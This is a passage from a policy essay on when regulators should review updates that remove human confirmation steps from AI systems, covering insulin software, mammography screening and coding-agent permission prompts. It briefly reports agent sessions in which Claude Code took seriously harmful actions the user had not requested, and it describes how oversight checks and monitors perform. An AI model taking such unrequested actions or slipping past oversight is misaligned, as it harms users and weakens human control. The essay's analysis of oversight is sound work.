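Removing the nurse's confirmation of insulin doses would need a full review, since nobody can take back a dose. A loan program that began refusing small loans without a loan officer might get a short review, if applicants could quickly get a person to reconsider. An example for the lowest level comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which let developers run coding agents in a sandbox. This is a closed-off part of the computer where the agents can run some commands without constantly asking for approval. This removes some checkpoints, but the sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do.

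The rule also has to account for prompts that achieve nothing. Suppose the insulin program asks the nurse to confirm a dose and then immediately asks "Are you sure?" with the same information on the screen, and an update deletes the second question. Every dose still needs her confirmation, but she has one fewer chance to stop it, so the update meets the third condition. Yet a full review would be absurd if the second question merely duplicated the first.

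The maker could use its records to show that the second question was a duplicate. If 400 of 10,000 proposed doses were wrong and nurses caught 240 of them at the first question, 160 would reach the second. If nurses never cancelled a dose there, the maker should be able to send a notice with the records attached and release the update immediately. If they cancelled 16 of the wrong doses there, the second question caught a tenth of the mistakes that got past the first, and the maker couldn't call it a duplicate. A confirmation by a second person should never qualify for this exception, since that person might notice something the first one missed.

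### What the reviews would cost

Gerke and colleagues warn that retesting people and organisations with each update would take time and money and could discourage valuable improvements. They also think makers already hesitate to propose updates, partly because proposing one can suggest that the current product is deficient.

The FDA's own fee for a 510(k) is fairly small. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists it as $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business, up 10% from the year before. A maker that submits through an accredited outside reviewer pays no FDA fee, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, though the reviewer will presumably charge for the work. Preparing the evidence probably costs a maker much more than the fee.

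Time matters more. The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the manufacturer. In Europe, a first certificate under the MDR has often taken more than a year. Approval of a single change should be much quicker, but the time depends on how busy the notified body is.

Suppose a hospital gives 200 insulin doses a day with the program, and a nurse takes 20 seconds to confirm each one. Keeping the confirmation for another 90 days would take about 100 hours of nursing time. If the version without the nurse is no more accurate than the old one, the wait would prevent an estimated 432 wrong doses. If the new version is as good alone as the old one was with the nurse, those hours are wasted. For a dangerous action, it seems reasonable to use that time once.

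The number of reviews would depend on how often makers remove checkpoints, which nobody knows. If 200 removals a year among American devices each needed a full 510(k), the standard fees would total about $5.7 million. That is 1.4% of the $418 million in base revenue the FDA plans to raise from device fees in the 2027 financial year. The extra work could still delay other reviews if the agency didn't hire more people.

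The FDA already charges different fees for different kinds of change to its highest-risk devices. A "30-day notice" costs $10,188, a "real-time supplement" $44,571 and a "180-day supplement" $95,510. The agency is thus used to graded review, but it would need a new category for the short reviews proposed here. The next opportunity to add one is the renewal of the FDA's authority to collect device fees, which expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA (2026) has held a public meeting on the terms for 2028 to 2032.

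AI agents can change much faster than insulin programs. Suppose a developer switches its agent to a new model four times in seven weeks. If each switch needed a 90-day review, all four would be pending before the developer got the first decision. A company that followed Singapore's guidance strictly, and treated every model update as material, might have to hold four full governance reviews in that time.

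A trigger based on removal would work better at this pace than one based on every new model. The developer would run the test on each new model with nobody answering the agent's requests, which a computer can do overnight. Most new models would presumably need no outside review, because the agent would still ask before the same actions. But if the model judges for itself when to ask, the results could change with every release. Developers could avoid many reviews by putting the most important approvals into fixed code, so that the agent can't delete a database without permission, whichever model it uses. IMDA already recommends such fixed safeguards over written instructions for higher-risk actions.

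### Would makers stop adding checkpoints?

A serious objection is that the rule could make new products less safe, because a maker that expects a review for removing a confirmation step may decide never to include that step. A cautious company that launched an agent with ten approval prompts would face a review whenever it dropped one, while a careless competitor that launched with none would face no reviews.

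The objection is weaker for devices that need approval before sale. The insulin maker can't avoid a review by leaving out the nurse, because it would have to convince the regulator at the start that the program is safe without her. That is probably harder than doing so later with data from real wards. The maker could also get the nurse's confirmation approved as a temporary step, with the test for ending it set in advance, as Utah did for its prescribing pilots.

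Makers might still hesitate to add confirmations after approval. Comparing each update with the last assessed version solves most of this problem. If the maker adds an extra confirmation in March and removes it in June, the program is back to what the regulator assessed, so the removal doesn't trigger a review. But the maker should have to report removing a confirmation that it added to correct a known danger, for example after a recall, because removing it would bring the danger back.

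None of these replies works well for agents that nobody assesses before launch. The careless competitor would escape review, and the rule would penalise the company that had been careful. Legislators could instead require a review whenever an agent takes serious and irreversible actions without a human checkpoint, whether or not it ever had one. This would treat both companies alike, but it would in effect mean licensing some agents before launch, which is a much bigger step than reviewing updates. A more modest option is to require agents' makers only to give notice when they remove a checkpoint. Giving notice takes so little effort that few companies would leave out a useful prompt to avoid it, and customers would at least learn that the agent no longer asks before acting.

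## The case for judging measured results, and how well human confirmation works

Sending every removed checkpoint to an outside reviewer makes sense only if checkpoints usually protect people. If nurses press "confirm" without reading, the insulin program is in effect already dosing patients by itself, and removing the button changes nothing for patients. The dosing model could also get worse on a new group of patients while the button is still in place and there is no update to review. Critics of a removal trigger therefore want regulators to track, throughout the product's use, how many patients get a wrong dose.

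### Monitoring instead of approving updates

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued for this kind of monitoring in response to the FDA proposal that led to predetermined change control plans. The debate at the time was whether makers should sell only the "locked" version a regulator had reviewed, or could also sell software that adapts. Babic and colleagues thought this distinction missed the main risks, which come from how predictive software works.

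They name three such risks. In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the right answer changes, as it might for the insulin program if a hospital switched to a faster-acting insulin. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example when a program trained on surgical wards starts to see many people on steroids, which raise blood sugar. The third is instability, where a small difference in the data produces a large difference in the output, so two nearly identical patients could get very different doses. The first two can affect a program that its maker never updates. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring and put less effort into plans for future changes.

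Their argument is about algorithms, but it extends easily to confirmations. Monitoring could reveal that a hospital had given one nurse forty screens, which no rule about updates covers. It could also reveal the effect of update 5, in which a new model calls the doctor less often. In remarks reproduced in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, the four researchers warn that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates" can cause costly mistakes.

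Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. Suppose severe low blood sugar normally follows one insulin dose in 1,000, and an update doubles that rate. A hospital that gives 200 doses a day would expect 12 cases in two months at the old rate and 24 at the new one. If it raised an alarm at 19 cases, it would have an 87% chance of noticing the change in that time and about a 4% chance of a false alarm. By the end of the two months, the update would have harmed about a dozen people. Pooling data from 30 hospitals would shorten the wait to two days, but about as many patients would be harmed, because the alarm would still require 19 cases.

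Removing the nurse's confirmation also removes some of the data that monitoring depends on. Each time she refuses a dose, she leaves a record of a possible mistake. Without those records, the hospital has to infer mistakes from patients' later blood sugar, which also depends on what they ate and how ill they were. The maker could pay specialists to review a random sample of doses afterwards, but somebody has to plan that review before the update goes out.

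### Fewer human readings in breast screening

The best evidence that less human checking can accompany better results comes from mammography. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a procedure in which most scans had only one human reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, an AI program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. It hid the marks at first, and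 radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

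| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase in these cancers. They estimated a 12% decrease, with a plausible range from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The procedure therefore passed, but the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers became rarer.

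This is strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned women to each procedure and followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. But the trial changed two things at once, removing the second reader from most scans and giving the remaining reader help from AI. It therefore can't show what would happen if a clinic where two readers already used the AI marks dropped one reader.

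MASAI also didn't test the program without a radiologist. The program flagged 655 scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women. If the program had issued the recalls itself, about 400 more women would have been called back. In a published statement that AJMC quotes, Gommers said that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

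The results may not apply even to the same change elsewhere. Hernström and colleagues note that the trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall few women. The radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A better average can also hide worse results in a subgroup. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI-supported group, 31 compared with 40, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

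MASAI used an older version of its software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a top score brings in a second radiologist, so the newer version would probably send more of the screen-detected cancers to two readers. This resembles update 5 in reverse, because the rule stays the same and a new model changes which cases get extra human attention. A later version could just as easily send fewer of these cancers to two readers.

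### How often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation

MASAI measured the results of a whole procedure. Other researchers deliberately show clinicians wrong advice and count how often the clinicians reject it. This comes closer to measuring q in the insulin formula, where q is the share of errors a person catches among those they see.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, about fictional patients. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations (112 of 680) and accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), even though on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. A maker therefore can't assume that staff who doubt a recommendation will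 reject it.

In the earlier insulin example, the nurse catches 60% of wrong doses, so 16 of the 40 wrong doses per thousand reach patients. If she caught 50%, 20 would reach them. To do as well without her, the model could then get at most 2% of doses wrong, rather than 1.6%. When the nurse sees every dose, this break-even error rate is the model's current error rate multiplied by the share of errors she misses.

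The formula also assumed that nurses never replace a correct dose with a wrong one, which the experiment gives reason to doubt. A nurse who rejected 16.5% of the 960 correct doses per thousand would turn down 158. If more than one in eight of those patients then got a wrong dose, she would cause more errors than the 20 she prevents. Someone who counts only the mistakes that a checkpoint stops will therefore overestimate its value.

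These numbers shouldn't go straight into a real safety file. The recommendations participants received were wrong more than half the time, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. A nurse whose program is wrong 4% of the time has much less reason to be suspicious, so she might catch fewer errors and reject fewer correct doses. The researchers also didn't verify anyone's professional licence. They counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which may slightly overstate the catch rate.

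Other experiments also find that people make worse decisions when the advice they get is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with AI support diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40% when it was wrong. That gap may overstate the software's influence, because cases that mislead software can also be harder for people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect among 27 radiologists. When the supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the radiologists' accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 45.5%, depending on their experience. They were reading test images, though, so no patient's care depended on their answers.

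Clinicians can also trust software too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found studies of over-reliance but also studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error. If doctors override 90 of every 100 drug-interaction warnings from prescribing software, for example, they may be ignoring real dangers, or the warnings may be about combinations that are harmless for those patients. The override rate is the same either way, so someone has to check which of the 90 overrides were right before using the rate to argue for removing the warnings.

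### Approval rates for AI agents

Developers of AI agents can count approvals on a scale that hospitals can't match. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users before running a command that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

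The approval rate alone can't establish whether users refuse the dangerous requests. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and users refuse 300 requests in total. The approval rate is 97% whether those 300 include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them. Nearly all requests are harmless, so the rate mostly reflects how users treat harmless requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that does measure the catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while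 testers refused only 6 that it had let through.

The testers had less at stake than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interrupting anyone. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that neither point is likely to explain all of it.

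Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. The change resembles update 4 to the insulin program, which turns on auto-confirm by default. It differs in important ways, because Anthropic replaced the person with another check, announced the change and published its reasons. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

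Experience changes how people supervise agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. It argues that laws shouldn't require approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

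The usage data can't show whether the interruptions came in time. An interruption halfway through a long programming task may be as good as a refusal at the start, since the user can often restore the old files. But interrupting doesn't help if the agent has already emailed a customer list to the wrong person.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. A plan is a single decision about something the user cares about, while requests come by the dozen and concern details. Some of the rejected plans were probably matters of taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that a developer might achieve more real human control by asking one well-placed question than a hundred small ones.

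### When people and AI do worse together

If people add errors as well as catching them, a program could do better alone than with a person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. For 171 of the measurements, the original researchers had also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

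A 2024 meta-analysis by the same three researchers, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern across 106 experiments, with a loss of 0.23. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a more specific finding from that analysis, that human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was already better than the person.

This comparison is between the combination and whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, which is sometimes the person, so it doesn't show that removing the person usually improves results. Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, the software alone 60%, and the two together 75%. The combination is worse than the doctor alone, but removing the doctor would cut accuracy from 75% to 60%. To know whether removing a checkpoint would help, a maker needs to compare the combination with the AI alone on the task in question.

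Researchers rarely collect the data for that comparison. Only 171 measurements, less than 9% of the total, include a test of the AI alone. They vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one product. The tasks range from writing to medical diagnosis, and many are nothing like approving a dose. AI agents did most of the finding and reading of papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

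The research also suggests ways to improve a weak checkpoint. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish cause. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the data from the 2024 study and finds signs that people do better with AI when they get explanations and learn how their decisions turned out. For example, a nurse who confirms insulin doses could see each patient's blood sugar four hours later. If that raised her catch rate from 50% to 70%, 12 wrong doses per thousand would reach patients instead of 20, without any change to the model.

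### What a catch rate leaves out

A catch rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose two of the model's 40 wrong doses are tenfold overdoses, and a hurried nurse notices only those two because the numbers look absurd. Her catch rate is 5%, but she may prevent most of the deaths. Planted errors should therefore include some of the worst mistakes the system could make, and the results should report the catch rate for those separately.

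Besides catching errors, confirmation can establish who is responsible for a decision. When a nurse confirms a dose, the hospital knows who made the decision and can ask her why. This is of little use if she had two seconds and no way to check the dose, and it may be unfair to blame her for a mistake she had no real chance to prevent. Still, if an update removes her confirmation, the maker and the hospital need to settle who is responsible for a wrong dose.

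For the loan program, it matters more that applicants can challenge a refusal, which requires reaching someone with the knowledge and authority to change it. A loan officer who confirms each refusal has at least seen the file. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank could provide this without having officers confirm every refusal, as long as they reconsidered any case on request. A test of the loan program's accuracy wouldn't show whether the bank had arranged this.

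*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people can come to use a program's output as a substitute for their own search and analysis. If nurses stop working out whether a dose makes sense, they may not be able to resume when the program fails. In MASAI, the software couldn't analyse 342 scans, so two radiologists read each one, as is standard. The clinics could do this because they still had enough radiologists who read scans every day.

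However, a nurse who clicks "confirm" without thinking isn't practising any skill either. Concern about skill is a reason to give staff regular cases to work out for themselves, which a hospital could do with or without the confirm button. How much skill people lose this way is also unclear. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't establish the long-term effect of working with AI on skill.

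### Does weak confirmation make a review unnecessary?

A maker could use this research to argue that it should be able to remove a checkpoint without asking anyone. Suppose it measured how often its nurses caught wrong doses and the rate was only 13.6%, the same as for Anthropic's testers. If the model gets 4% of doses wrong, or 40 per thousand, about 35 of those already reach patients. Removing the confirmation would let through about 5 more, but a small improvement in the model, to a 3.5% error rate, would offset them. A long review of such an update looks hard to justify.

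But if the regulator approved the program in the belief that nurses caught 60% of the errors, it expected 16 wrong doses per thousand, and the product on sale lets through 35. The maker's evidence that the checkpoint is weak is therefore also evidence that the product is less safe than the regulator thought. Deleting the button wouldn't fix this. The maker would have to greatly improve the model, help nurses catch more errors, or persuade the regulator that 35 per thousand is acceptable.

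Supporters of monitoring might answer that regulators seldom have a figure in mind for how many errors nurses catch, and that it makes more sense to compare an update with what happens on wards than with an expectation in an old file. This is reasonable and would favour many removals. It also makes measurement before the removal more important, because the maker can't know what happens on wards until somebody has counted the errors that nurses catch, the correct doses they wrongly change and the mistakes the program makes alone.

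Such tests don't have to be as big as MASAI, which needed more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first screening to the final results. If removing a checkpoint always required a trial that large, hardly any checkpoints would be removed, and some patients would be worse off. With one planted command for each of its 1,053 testers, Anthropic could estimate the catch rate to within about two percentage points. A maker could also plant wrong doses in a simulator, and run the new version silently alongside the old one to measure how often it errs when no nurse checks it.

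Both sides therefore need much the same evidence about the unaided system, but disagree mainly about when to collect it and who should judge it. Where people can undo mistakes, waiting for results from real use does little harm, and they may learn more from those results than from any test. With insulin, patients would be harmed by mistakes made before the results came in. As for who should judge, university researchers ran MASAI with the approval of Sweden's ethics authority and published the results for others to criticise. Anthropic hired outside firms to attack its automated check and published much of what they found, but it decided for itself that the results were good enough.
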